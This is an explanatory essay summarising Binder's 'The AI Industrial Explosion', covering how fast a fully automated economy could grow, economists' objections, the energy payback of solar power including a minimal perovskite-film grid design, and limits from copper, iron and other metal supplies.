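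An average construction lag of four to six months lengthens the fastest scenario's first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. With a half-year lag and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If people save 30% of output and new capital takes a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% barely speeds up growth, because the industries that make capital goods cannot absorb the money any faster.

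Tearing down what the economy no longer needs would not help much either. Binder finds that salvage would save a few months at best. The United States has about $50 trillion in buildings and equipment, but much of it is housing, shops and offices that people are using, and an apartment block contains little that a factory can use.

The fastest scenario is weak at the start because it assumes that every plant runs around the clock from the first day, when there are hardly any robots to staff the extra shifts. Binder expects people to fill many of these jobs, so factory employment might rise during the boom before it fell. The model also starts when full automation already works, so its timeline excludes any years that companies spend developing capable robots or learning to build automated factories.

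### Changing how things are made

All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. Full automation would reverse that, and the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow with methods suited to the new prices. Before allowing for consumption, it puts the maximum growth rate at between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

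The most secure gain comes from removing what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. The 0.68 figure uses a separate construction lag for each industry and assumes that AI shortens each lag to the fastest time anyone has shown to be possible.

Three further changes are less certain. First, AI might run every plant as well as the best ones. The top tenth of American plants get at least 50% more from their inputs than the average, and Binder assumes that better management could close about a third of the gap. Second, companies could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine made to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles yearly, because the economy will be a billion times larger when the machine wears out. Third, companies could use more labour and fewer specialised machines,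 because robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace. With all four changes, the rate reaches 1.28 to 1.41.

The US input-output tables go back to 1947, and the growth rate Binder calculates from them for an economy with free labour has more than halved since then. The rate fell because progress in manufacturing has mostly meant replacing workers with machines, which ties up more capital for the same output. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill needed fifty workers where a 2017 mill needs five, but the older mill used less capital per ton of steel. If robots are cheap, the older design is better for fast growth.

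Binder uses a computer program to choose the best method for each product from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Only 97 of the 398 products are similar enough across the decades to compare. A product made by an old method must use that year's inputs throughout, so aluminium from a 1972 smelter also needs 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. The growth rate is 1.12 when only goods that can be compared by the ton or kilowatt-hour are included and the human overheads are removed. Adding the less certain comparisons, better management and shorter-lived equipment raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84. Construction lags limit the gains because they slow a fast-growing economy the most.

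These faster rates deserve less weight than the first estimate. The 2017 methods all ran together in one real economy, but nobody has run the combinations in the third part. Binder's limits on how cheaply companies could build each kind of equipment came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. The estimates of how readily companies swap machines for labour come from small changes in wages, but Binder applies them to a fall of 92%.

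### Why most economists expect much less

Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Liang Jie (梁捷, 2026) explains the method in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who wants to try mass unemployment?"). Acemoglu divides the economy into tasks, then multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. If AI cut costs by 13% on 5% of tasks, for example, productivity would rise by about 0.65%.

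Binder objects that this forecast in effect assumes AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level for a decade. Acemoglu's formula also measures only a one-time saving from doing existing work more cheaply. It leaves out robots that build more robots, the source of all the growth in Binder's calculation. The two results do not contradict each other, because Acemoglu assumes that AI takes over few tasks and Binder assumes that it takes over all of them.

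A more recent critique starts from much greater confidence in AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that its abilities are exploding and that standard growth theory permits yearly doublings. They still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth, they argue, would require all of the following:

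- automation that spreads quickly through the whole economy;
- continued high spending on the goods and services that AI automates;
- buyers for the output, and companies willing to invest in producing it;
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value;
- explosive technological progress, because AI automates research.

Binder's calculation does not need the last of these conditions, since it assumes no new technology beyond automation. The condition about spending concerns GDP, which Binder does not try to forecast. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all products, weighted by their shares of spending. If factory goods made up 20% of spending and doubled every year while nothing else grew, GDP would grow at about 14% a year. If they became so cheap that their share fell to 5%, GDP would grow at only 3.5% a year, even with factory output still doubling every year.

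However, that could not last if owners kept reinvesting. GDP includes the machines companies buy to expand, so an economy that put half its output into new factories would have a large share of spending in its fastest-growing industries. The objection about spending therefore depends heavily on the objection about investment. Companies build factories when they expect customers, and people who have lost their wages may buy less. Binder answers that firms and countries would reinvest to keep up with their rivals. This is plausible for states in an arms race, but less so for a company deciding whether to build a tenth car plant.

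The two sides are also talking about different periods. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US real GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. If full automation arrived in 2030, Binder's middle estimates imply that power output would first double in about 2034, so Moll and Imas could win their bet even if Binder is right. Binder treats a few years' delay in adopting the technology as negligible compared with the uncertainty over when it will arrive. That is fair for a claim about what will eventually happen, but a delay of that length matters for a forecast about the 2030s.

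### Tasks that resist automation

The "weak links" argument concerns the assumption of full automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth cannot speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. The results of the model that Jones and Tonetti built on this idea vary widely with its inputs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes its projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the model's fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040.

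The historical evidence behind the model is less solid than the model's precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industry had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that the tasks companies automate at any given time have higher than average labour costs.

Many of the tasks that economists expect to resist automation do not affect Binder's result, which requires machines to do the work of manufacturing, construction, mining and power generation. Binder accepts that people may still do the babysitting and singing, and that these may become expensive, but new factories need neither. Tasks that are hard to automate within those four industries, such as the upkeep of chipmaking equipment, could still change the result.

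In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu review the wider debate, including objections about regulation and production bottlenecks. Like Binder, they think labour is probably the only major input that the economy cannot readily expand by spending more. But according to Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, because several counterarguments are plausible and no model of growth is without flaws. Binder's tables help with the flaws in the models by replacing a single quantity called "capital" with hundreds of recorded purchases, but they do little to answer the counterarguments.

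Regulation is the clearest case. The third part of the study assumes that AI eliminates permit delays, although in practice a government could hold up every mine, power line and factory for years. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so some country would allow it and grow rich. But that country would first need chips, machine tools and capable AI, which governments can withhold. The same essay mentions that the United States temporarily placed export controls on an AI model, Claude Fable 5, days after its release.

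History is weak evidence for or against explosive growth. People who expect such growth often point to the Industrial Revolution, when growth in British output per person rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07% a year to 1.02%. Clancy (2026) argues in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* that output already varied so much from year to year that growth of ten times the average was fairly common. A jump equally large relative to year-to-year swings would bring growth today to only about 2.8%. This weakens the argument from precedent, but Binder's estimate does not rely on precedent.

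Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The forecasters' median was 5% at first, and the experts' was 25%. After the two groups read each other's reasoning, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5%, while the experts' was still 25%.

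### What a table in dollars can hide

Binder's work shows that no broad industry, including steel, machinery and construction, needs so much capital that output could not double roughly every year once machines did the work. Anyone who accepts full automation but still expects slow growth has to name the input, rule or lack of demand that would cause it. The tables do not estimate the probability of full automation. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, to a discussion forum made the same point, writing that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

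They also cannot show that every component can scale. A table in dollars treats a good as available to any industry that pays for it. If a machine that only one company can make costs little compared with total output, it appears as a small number, and the model expands its supply as easily as that of bricks. The data are also less detailed than the 398 industries suggest. Purchases are recorded for each industry, but capital figures cover only about 70 broad groups, and each industry is assigned its group's average. The model therefore assumes that a chip fab needs the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of electronics.

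Finer tables have so far produced faster growth estimates, with an American growth rate of 0.54 for 45 industries, 0.57 for 71 and 0.61 for 398, so averaging industries together does not by itself inflate the result. The estimate could still be too high if spending more on some input does not increase its supply within a year or two. The model leaves out the waiting lists of several years for turbines and transformers because time in a queue is not construction time. That is right for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but a country at the start of the transition would have to wait.

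Chips are the most disputed case. Binder, writing as djbinder, doubts that they would limit growth, because they are a small part of the capital required, but grants that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

Energy is easier to check because engineers can measure it in kilowatt-hours, while the tables record it in dollars. It is also where the national accounts fit the proposed loop least well, because the rates of 0.56 and 0.79 describe an economy that runs largely on fossil fuels. Binder finds that an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would grow more slowly.

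## Energy accounting: how fast solar power can reproduce itself

A loop that runs only on solar power cannot grow faster than 1 divided by its energy payback time, which is how long the panels need to generate the energy that went into building them. If the payback time is $T$ and the fleet of panels grows at a rate $g$, building new panels uses a fraction $gT$ of the fleet's output. When $gT$ reaches 1, no energy is left for any other purpose.

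### What silicon panels achieve today

To measure energy payback, researchers add up the energy behind every material and fuel that goes into a solar plant, from the quartz quarry onward. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar et al., 2024) does this for a typical large American plant with silicon panels that turn to follow the sun. The benchmark plant, in Kansas, pays back in 0.6 years. Payback takes 0.5 years in the best case, in Phoenix with low-carbon suppliers, and 1.2 years in the worst, in Seattle with high-carbon suppliers. For systems made in Europe, Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) gives 0.9 years in the south of the continent and 1.1 in the north. The 2026 edition (Philipps and Warmuth) again puts it at about one year.

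Panels used to have much longer energy payback times. Lindmayer (1977), in *Solar breeder*, calculated 6.4 years for the panels of the day. NLR's *Energy Payback* (1999), a fact sheet from the US government's renewable energy laboratory, put the figure for common rooftop systems at four years. One reason payback time has fallen is that manufacturers now use about 2 grams of silicon per watt, down from 16 in 2004. Fraunhofer ISE finds that over the last 24 years payback time fell by 15.7% with each doubling of cumulative production.

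*Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026) combines 83 assessments of factories in the silicon supply chain, and future estimates will probably draw on it. The factories' customers submitted these assessments to French solar tenders, which favour low-carbon panels, so these factories may be cleaner than the industry as a whole.

### Fuel saved and electricity delivered

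Most published payback times count more energy than the panel delivers. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) defines payback in non-renewable primary energy, which is the energy in fuel before a power station burns it. Fraunhofer ISE assumes that power stations turn 35% of that energy into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour from a panel counts as 2.9 kilowatt-hours of fuel saved. This is sensible for someone who wants to replace a coal plant, but it gives the same panel in the same sunshine a longer payback time where the local power stations are more efficient, because the panel saves less fuel there.

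A closed solar loop has no power stations to replace, so its payback time depends on how much electricity it takes to build a panel and how much the panel generates. Making a panel takes both electricity and heat from fuel. If every input were electricity from the power stations that panels are normally assumed to replace, the conversion would cancel out and the published figure would stand. If every input were heat from coal or gas, and electric furnaces replaced it unit for unit, the payback time would be 2.9 times the published figure.

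Binder calculates an energy payback time of 1.57 years from the national accounts. Smith and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their benchmark plant uses 0.07 units of primary energy for each unit of electricity it generates over 30 years. Its energy payback time is 0.6 years if it gets credit for saved fuel, and 2.1 years (7% of 30 years) if the loop has to replace every unit of fuel with a unit of electricity. Binder's figure falls between the two, which is some reassurance that the accounts are not badly misleading about energy.

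### An economy that runs only on sunlight

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder changes the energy supply of the automated economy from the third part, in which robots do all the work, plants run emergency hours and there are no offices. Every industry now uses electricity from large solar farms with today's panels instead of fossil fuels. The table compares the two versions' payback times in years. Neither version allows for consumption or construction lags.

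| | Present energy mix | All-electric, solar-powered |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Maximum growth rate (per year)** | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| **Doubling time (months)** | 7 | 17 |

Switching to solar power cuts the growth rate by more than half. Electric power alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year, but the rate is lower, at 0.48, because other industries also need electricity to expand. At that rate, about three-quarters of all electricity goes into building more generating capacity. An economy that kept burning fossil fuels could grow faster, but Binder notes that its carbon dioxide emissions would be vast long before the fuel ran out.

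The long-standing worry that a fast-growing solar industry would use up all the energy it generated was fair for the panels of 1999. The world's solar capacity grew by about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024. At that rate, a fleet with a four-year energy payback would use 96% of its output to build more panels, while one with Binder's 1.57-year payback would use 38%. A closed loop would have to grow without the coal and gas that the actual industry could draw on, and its intended growth rate would be much higher than 27% a year.

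### Factories under their own panels

*Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays* (Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues, 1977), a study from the American solar manufacturer Solarex, examined whether a panel factory could run on electricity from its own panels. It called such a plant a solar breeder. The plant would draw electricity from an array on its roof, add some of the panels it made to the array and sell the rest. Its materials and equipment would still come from outside. The panels it sold would offset the energy used to produce those inputs by generating power for their buyers.

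If the plant sells every panel, it breaks even after

$$t = P_N + \sqrt{P_N^2 + 2P_N P_D + 2P_D^2}$$

where $P_D$ is the payback time for the electricity the plant uses directly and $P_N$ the payback time for its materials and equipment. A plant that made everything in-house would have $P_N = 0$ and break even after 1.4 payback times, or nine years with the panels of 1977. If direct electricity were a third of the total, it would take 1.7 payback times, or eleven years. Breaking even takes longer than one payback time because the most recently sold panels have barely started to repay.

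The equations for a breeder that keeps enlarging its roof became too complex to solve by hand, so Lindmayer and colleagues wrote a computer model. It follows silicon through up to nine steps from quartzite to finished panel, and includes daily variation in sunshine, a battery, and stocks of half-finished goods between the steps. When power runs short, steps that can stop overnight do so, but an arc furnace has to keep running. The stocks partly replace the battery, since wafers made on a sunny day let the next step continue after the wafer saws stop.

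Solarex built a factory in Frederick, Maryland, in 1981. Clean Energy Authority's *BP Solar to close iconic solar-powered building, refocus solar efforts* reports that its sloping, south-facing roof carried what was then the world's largest solar array. Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring* puts the array at 200 kilowatts. To supply all the energy used to make its panels, a factory needs an array with a capacity equal to its yearly production multiplied by the energy payback time in years. With a payback time of 6.4 years, 200 kilowatts could have supported only about 31 kilowatts of new panels a year. BP later bought Solarex, moved panel production abroad, and announced that it would close the building in early 2012.

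Another American panel factory used its own product on a smaller scale. According to *APS Fairfield*, by its architects Kiss + Cathcart, panels on the building powered the control centre's lighting and air conditioning. *The solar breeder factory* (Hebert, Nowlan and colleagues, 2010) revived the larger idea by proposing plants that each make 25 megawatts of panels a year. With Binder's payback time, such a plant would need about 39 megawatts of its own panels, or 19 months of production. That requirement is large but no longer absurd, as it would have been with the panels of 1977, when the plant would have needed 160 megawatts.

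### A grid designed for fast reproduction

Continuing the industry's past trend would not cut energy payback time to days. If payback time falls 15.7% with each doubling of cumulative production, going from one year to ten days would take about 21 more doublings, and by then the panels would need far more sunlight than the Earth receives. More efficient chemistry would not cut it to days either, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.

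Binder addresses this by using much less material. According to Fraunhofer ISE, a standard panel weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, about two-thirds of it glass, and much of that mass is needed for the panel to survive 25 years outdoors. Durability matters little in a system that doubles every few weeks, so Binder designs each part of the solar grid to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines roll it out over the ground like plastic mulch on a farm and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a class of crystal that absorbs light so well that half a micrometre is enough. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared, and together they turn about 25% of the sunlight into electricity. The perovskite accounts for only 7% of the energy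 needed to make the film. The plastic accounts for nearly half, and the aluminium oxide that keeps out moisture for another 30%.

Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for transmission to the factories. Converters today would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a system that has to grow quickly, so Binder uses ordinary silicon, which requires a heavier magnetic core. The transmission line is bare aluminium on steel towers, at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential.

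The design stores energy in iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. The ore costs almost nothing, but the batteries lose about 45% of the energy that goes into them, so the field needs about a third more panels than it would without storage.

The table gives the energy needed to build each part, per watt of steady power delivered 1,000 kilometres away. One watt amounts to 0.0864 megajoules a day, and dividing by this gives the payback time. (Binder reports a single figure for the cable, converter and line. The split here follows from the design's cost for each.)

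| Part | Energy to build (megajoules per watt) | Payback (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel film | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Collection cable | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Converter | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Transmission line | 0.50 | 5.8 |
| Iron-air storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| **Whole system** | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The transmission line takes more energy to build than the rest of the system combined. The system would generate the energy used to build it in 4.3 days if the factories stood next to the solar field, and in 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away. Over a distance of 1,000 kilometres, storage saves energy because without it the line would have to carry the full noon peak and would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium. The system would then take 12.3 days to generate the energy used to build it.

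### From ten days to sixteen

A payback time of 10.4 days would by itself allow a doubling every week. But the system also has to build the smelters, mills and assembly plants that make its parts, and at this speed the energy needed to build them becomes significant. An ordinary smelter runs for decades, so the energy that went into building it adds almost nothing to each tonne of metal. In a system that grows at a rate $g$, the average machine is only $1/g$ old, so the energy that went into building it is spread over much less output.

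Binder measures this with a breakeven time for each kind of plant, which is how long it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy it took to build. If step $k$ adds $T_k$ to the payback time directly and its plant has a breakeven time $b_k$, the growth rate satisfies

$$\frac{1}{g} = \sum_k T_k + g\sum_k T_k b_k$$

The first sum is 10.4 days and the second is 154 days². Solving for the growth rate $g$ gives 0.054 per day, so the doubling time is 13 days and the average machine is about 19 days old.

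Aluminium is the largest item. A smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces 810 tonnes of metal a year, which represents about 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in 16 days. The metal adds 3.0 days to the payback time, and building the smelting cells adds another 2.5. The fab that makes silicon switches for the converters is a more extreme case. Its direct energy use adds only 0.12 days, but building it adds a full day because it takes 151 days to break even. Fast growth is hardest for industries that need a lot of equipment for little throughput, such as semiconductor manufacturing.

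Delays account for the rest. Copper takes a week to refine, a solar field laid at dusk generates no power until sunrise, and Binder assumes that most plants take two to three weeks to build. The hottest plants take up to five weeks because heating them too quickly would crack their linings. With these delays, the system could double no faster than once every 16 days.

The 16-day doubling time changes surprisingly little under less favorable assumptions. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the figure before lags would rise from 13 days to 32. If every plant took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, the equations would still give a doubling time of about a month. Builders would then have to start each plant when the whole system was about a fortieth of the size it would reach by the plant's opening day. The equations allow this because energy is the only input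 they count for a half-built factory.

For the same reason, the 16 days is an upper bound on speed, not a forecast. Binder's calculation counts the energy that goes into the grid and its factories and treats every other input as free. Adding another scarce input to this kind of model can only slow growth. Binder's tables show that the effect could be large, since an economy with free energy and present-day machinery would still grow at a rate of only about 1.5 a year. On those figures, a perfect solar grid would cut the doubling time of the all-solar economy from 17 months to between five and six. Doubling in weeks would require machine tools, steel mills and everything else to improve as much as the panels.

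### The untested parts

Several parts of the design do not yet exist at the necessary scale. PV Tech's *Lifecycle study of perovskites finds lower environmental impact than silicon modules* describes perovskite panels from a production line in Germany, but those panels put the perovskite on top of silicon, and the study assumes they last 25 years. They are good evidence that a factory can make perovskite cells, but only weak evidence for a plastic film with no silicon underneath.

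The film's lifetime matters less while growth is fast. In a system that doubled every 16 days, nearly three-quarters of all the film ever laid would be less than a month old, so even film that failed after a month would not slow growth much. Once growth slowed, such a short lifetime would become a serious burden, because robots would have to replace the film in every field twelve times a year.

The batteries depend on a catalyst of iron, nitrogen and carbon that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, well short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder considers the catalyst's durability the biggest open assumption in the storage design. If it fails, switching to simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%.

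The assumption about robots is harder to replace. Binder takes the hours that human crews need to erect towers and install converters, and assigns them to robots that draw about one kilowatt. The result depends entirely on having enough robots that can do the work, and barely on how much power they use, because the energy involved is trivial.

Claude did much of the detailed engineering. One version helped design the grid, and a later one sized the 36 kinds of plant that would make it and estimated how long each would take to build. Binder compared the ten most important kinds with the corresponding American industries. Most would be between one and six times lighter, while the trucks for final delivery would be 19 times lighter because they would run 24 hours a day.

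Binder advises against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but regards a payback of roughly ten days as fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials and parts. This limits the effect of an error in any one of them, but helps less if the same model was too optimistic about all of them or left something out. An energy budget also cannot show whether mines could supply the film's iodine and caesium.

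### Night, cloud and winter

The storage in Binder's design holds about 12 hours of output, which is enough for one night. On the same figures, an extra week of storage would add about four weeks to the payback time. Storing enough to maintain full output through 90 dark days would add about a year and cancel most of the advantage over today's panels. Such a loop is therefore best built in a desert near the tropics, where sunlight weakens little in winter.

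The problem looks much worse in a cloudy place with today's equipment. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) models an electricity supply for Central Europe that is 80% wind and 20% solar. The measure is energy return, which is the electricity a system delivers over its life divided by the primary energy it takes to build, run and maintain.

| Backup | Energy return |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7–16.0 |
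| Batteries for 1 hour | 7.1–12.5 |
| Batteries for 24 hours | 0.7–2.3 |
| Seasonal hydrogen | 3.4–7.7 |
| Hydrogen and 1-hour batteries | 2.9–6.8 |

A return below 1 means that the system never repays its energy. Batteries that last a few hours can move power from noon to evening, and can do so every day, but this builds up no reserve for two dark and windless weeks in January. Long power lines help less than one might hope, because such weather often covers much of the continent at once. Hydrogen can hold a reserve for months, at a high price in energy. If the system lasts 30 years, a return of 3.4 to 7.7 corresponds to a payback time of roughly four to nine years. A loop with that payback time could not double faster than once every three to six years. (This is somewhat too pessimistic for a young system, because Beck's figures include replacement parts that it would not need for years.)

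Beck's case is harsher than any a closed loop would face, because a national grid must serve people where they live and whenever they want power. A loop could choose its site and stop work when there was no sunlight, as in the Solarex model. Stopping would slow its growth, however, because idle factories produce nothing. Without storage, Binder's 1,000-kilometre design doubles every 23 days at best instead of every 16. Some plants also cannot stop safely. An aluminium cell that cools down may need a week or two of careful heating before it works again, so the loop would need enough storage to keep such plants hot even if everything else shut down at dusk.

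## Metals, fuels and land

A growing loop can't get all its metal from scrap, because each doubling of its machinery takes as much new metal as the existing machinery contains. The mines therefore have to keep expanding, and as they expand they move on to poorer ore.

### What poorer ore costs

Ore grade is the share of the rock that is metal. At a grade of 0.5%, a copper mine has to dig up and crush 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and at half that grade, 400 tonnes. The mill then produces a concentrate of about 30% copper, however poor the ore was, so smelting costs stay the same. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore assumes that halving the grade doubles mining costs but not smelting costs.

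This assumption lies between two results that Binder cites. Fizaine and Court (2015) compared 34 metals and found that halving the ore grade raises energy use along the whole supply chain by only about half. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) looked at mining and milling alone and found that energy use rises more steeply than Binder assumes, because mills must grind poor ore more finely.

For scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc, gold and silver, this gradual rise may give way to a sudden jump. As Binder reports, Skinner proposed in 1976 that these metals occur in the crust in two forms, with little in between. Some of the metal forms distinct mineral grains, which a mill can separate from crushed rock. The rest is single atoms scattered through the crystals of common silicate minerals, which can be extracted only by chemically destroying the rock. For copper, the jump probably comes at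 a grade of about 0.1%, below which the energy cost increases by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000. Iron, aluminium and silicon have no such jump.

### Copper

The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, so miners now crush about four times as much rock per tonne of copper. Binder cites work by Northey and colleagues showing that mined ore is now about as poor as the average remaining deposit, so miners have little left to gain by choosing richer deposits.

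Mines produced an estimated 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's yearly summary (Flanagan 2026, *Copper*). Reserves, the copper that companies could profitably extract today, are 980 million tonnes. Identified resources, which include reserves, total 1.5 billion tonnes, and undiscovered deposits may hold another 3.5 billion.

Reserves are a poor guide to when a metal will run out. USGS (2026) calls them a "working inventory", which companies add to as they need it. In 1970, copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since extracted 712 million tonnes, and reserves are now 3.5 times as large. But companies had half a century to find that copper, and a loop that doubled every year would need much faster exploration.

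Binder estimates how costs would rise if the economy grew and kept using copper in today's proportions. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy twice the size would need about twice as much in total. The table's totals for larger economies are multiples of today's total.

| Size of economy | Copper mined to date (billion tonnes) | Ore grade | Rock per tonne of copper (tonnes) | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
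|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 | 0.5% | 200 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 0.37% | 270 | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 4.0 | 0.25% | 400 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 8.0 | 0.15% | 670 | 3.3 |

The last row is doubtful. It requires 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, but Flanagan's figures total only 5.0 billion, including undiscovered deposits. A grade of 0.15% is also below the 0.2% that Binder gives as the practical minimum for ordinary milling, and Binder accepts that the extrapolation probably stops holding around this point. A tenfold expansion is only a little over three doublings, so without a substitute, copper could limit a fast-growing loop within a few years.

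Before that point, poorer ore would raise costs but not stop growth. S&P Global (2025) finds that 26 copper projects due to start by 2030 will cost an average of $22,359 per tonne of yearly output, or about 2.3 years of sales at 2025 prices. If capital costs were 3.3 times as high and the copper price stayed the same, a mine would cost 7.6 years of sales, about the same ratio as the American power industry has now. Binder finds that realistic increases in the cost of metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy.

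The speed of mining is the more immediate difficulty. Doubling the world's stock of copper in one year would take 800 million tonnes, about 35 times what mines produced in 2025. The first doublings of an automated economy would need less because they would not have to duplicate every house and its wiring, and buildings take 42% of the copper used in the United States. Even so, mines would have to be among the first things the robots expanded.

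Aluminium is the main substitute for copper. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. By the figures in Binder's solar design, a kilogram of aluminium takes about twice as much energy to make as a kilogram of copper, so the two cables take about the same energy to make. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. The extra size hardly matters for a transformer in a field, but it could be a problem for motors in tight spaces, such as a robot's wrist.

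### Other metals

The table gives Binder's estimates of how much more capital mines would need per tonne of other metals.

| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron matters most, because a fast-growing economy consists largely of steel. The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst, so costs can't rise far. Iron ore reserves equal 76 years of present output, but they would last less than six years if output doubled every year. Known resources would add about two more years. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and the electricity needed for smelting limits its supply.

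Nickel production is harder to expand because little nickel is in rich deposits. Nodules on one stretch of the Pacific floor hold about 270 million tonnes, roughly twice the reserves on land. Nobody had mined them commercially by 2025, mainly because international rules were unfinished. Dysprosium, which helps the magnets in motors withstand heat, occurs mixed with other rare-earth metals. To get enough of it, miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times as much unwanted material.

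Binder gives no such estimates for gold and silver. One reader objected that producing today's quantities of both from common rock would cost more than the whole economy's output, and that electronics need gold. This is a worst case, since it assumes the ores are gone and demand has not fallen. Most gold goes into jewellery and bars, which a chip industry could buy and melt down. Silver may be a bigger problem, because today's silicon panels use it for their electrical contacts, but Binder's plastic film uses carbon and zinc oxide instead.

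### Materials for a very large solar build-out

Two estimates of the copper needed for planetary-scale solar power look inconsistent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates 20 billion tonnes for panels covering an area equal to 2% of the oceans. Binder's minimal solar grid, the design with a ten-day energy payback, would need only 5.3 billion tonnes to cover all the world's land, an area about twenty times larger.

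Part of the difference comes from how much power each square metre is assumed to supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse count 500 watts, roughly the strongest sunlight they expect the area to receive, and multiply the total power by 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Binder's film delivers about 40 watts on average, after allowing for night and conversion losses. At that output, MacAskill and Moorhouse's panels would supply about 16 times the world's present energy use, well short of the hundredfold increase they have in mind.

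The rest of the difference comes from how much copper each watt requires. Figures like 5.5 tonnes per megawatt normally refer to a solar farm's output in full sun. At the sunny site Binder assumes, a panel averages about 16% of that output, so a farm built with 5.5 tonnes per megawatt would use 34 tonnes for each megawatt of steady power. Binder's grid uses only 0.9 tonnes because it sends power over long distances through aluminium and its copper cables are as thin as they can be without overheating at noon.

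The grid's parts last only a year, so it would need new copper even after it stopped growing. If recycling lost 5% of the copper at each yearly replacement, a grid that covered all the land would need 260 million tonnes of new copper a year, 11 times what mines produce now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that 20 billion tonnes of copper is more than the world's known and undiscovered deposits contain, but reply that the continental crust holds thousands of times more than their panels would need. (They put the deposits at 6.6 billion tonnes, but their sum counts reserves twice and includes copper already mined.) However, average crust is only 0.006% copper, far below Skinner's barrier. If copper took 100 times as much energy to produce, the payback time of Binder's grid would rise from ten days to about seven weeks. A loop would do better to switch to aluminium.

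Other elements in Binder's design run short much sooner than copper. The table compares the design's needs with reserves. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), and covering all land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
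| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 87,000 | 3,200 |

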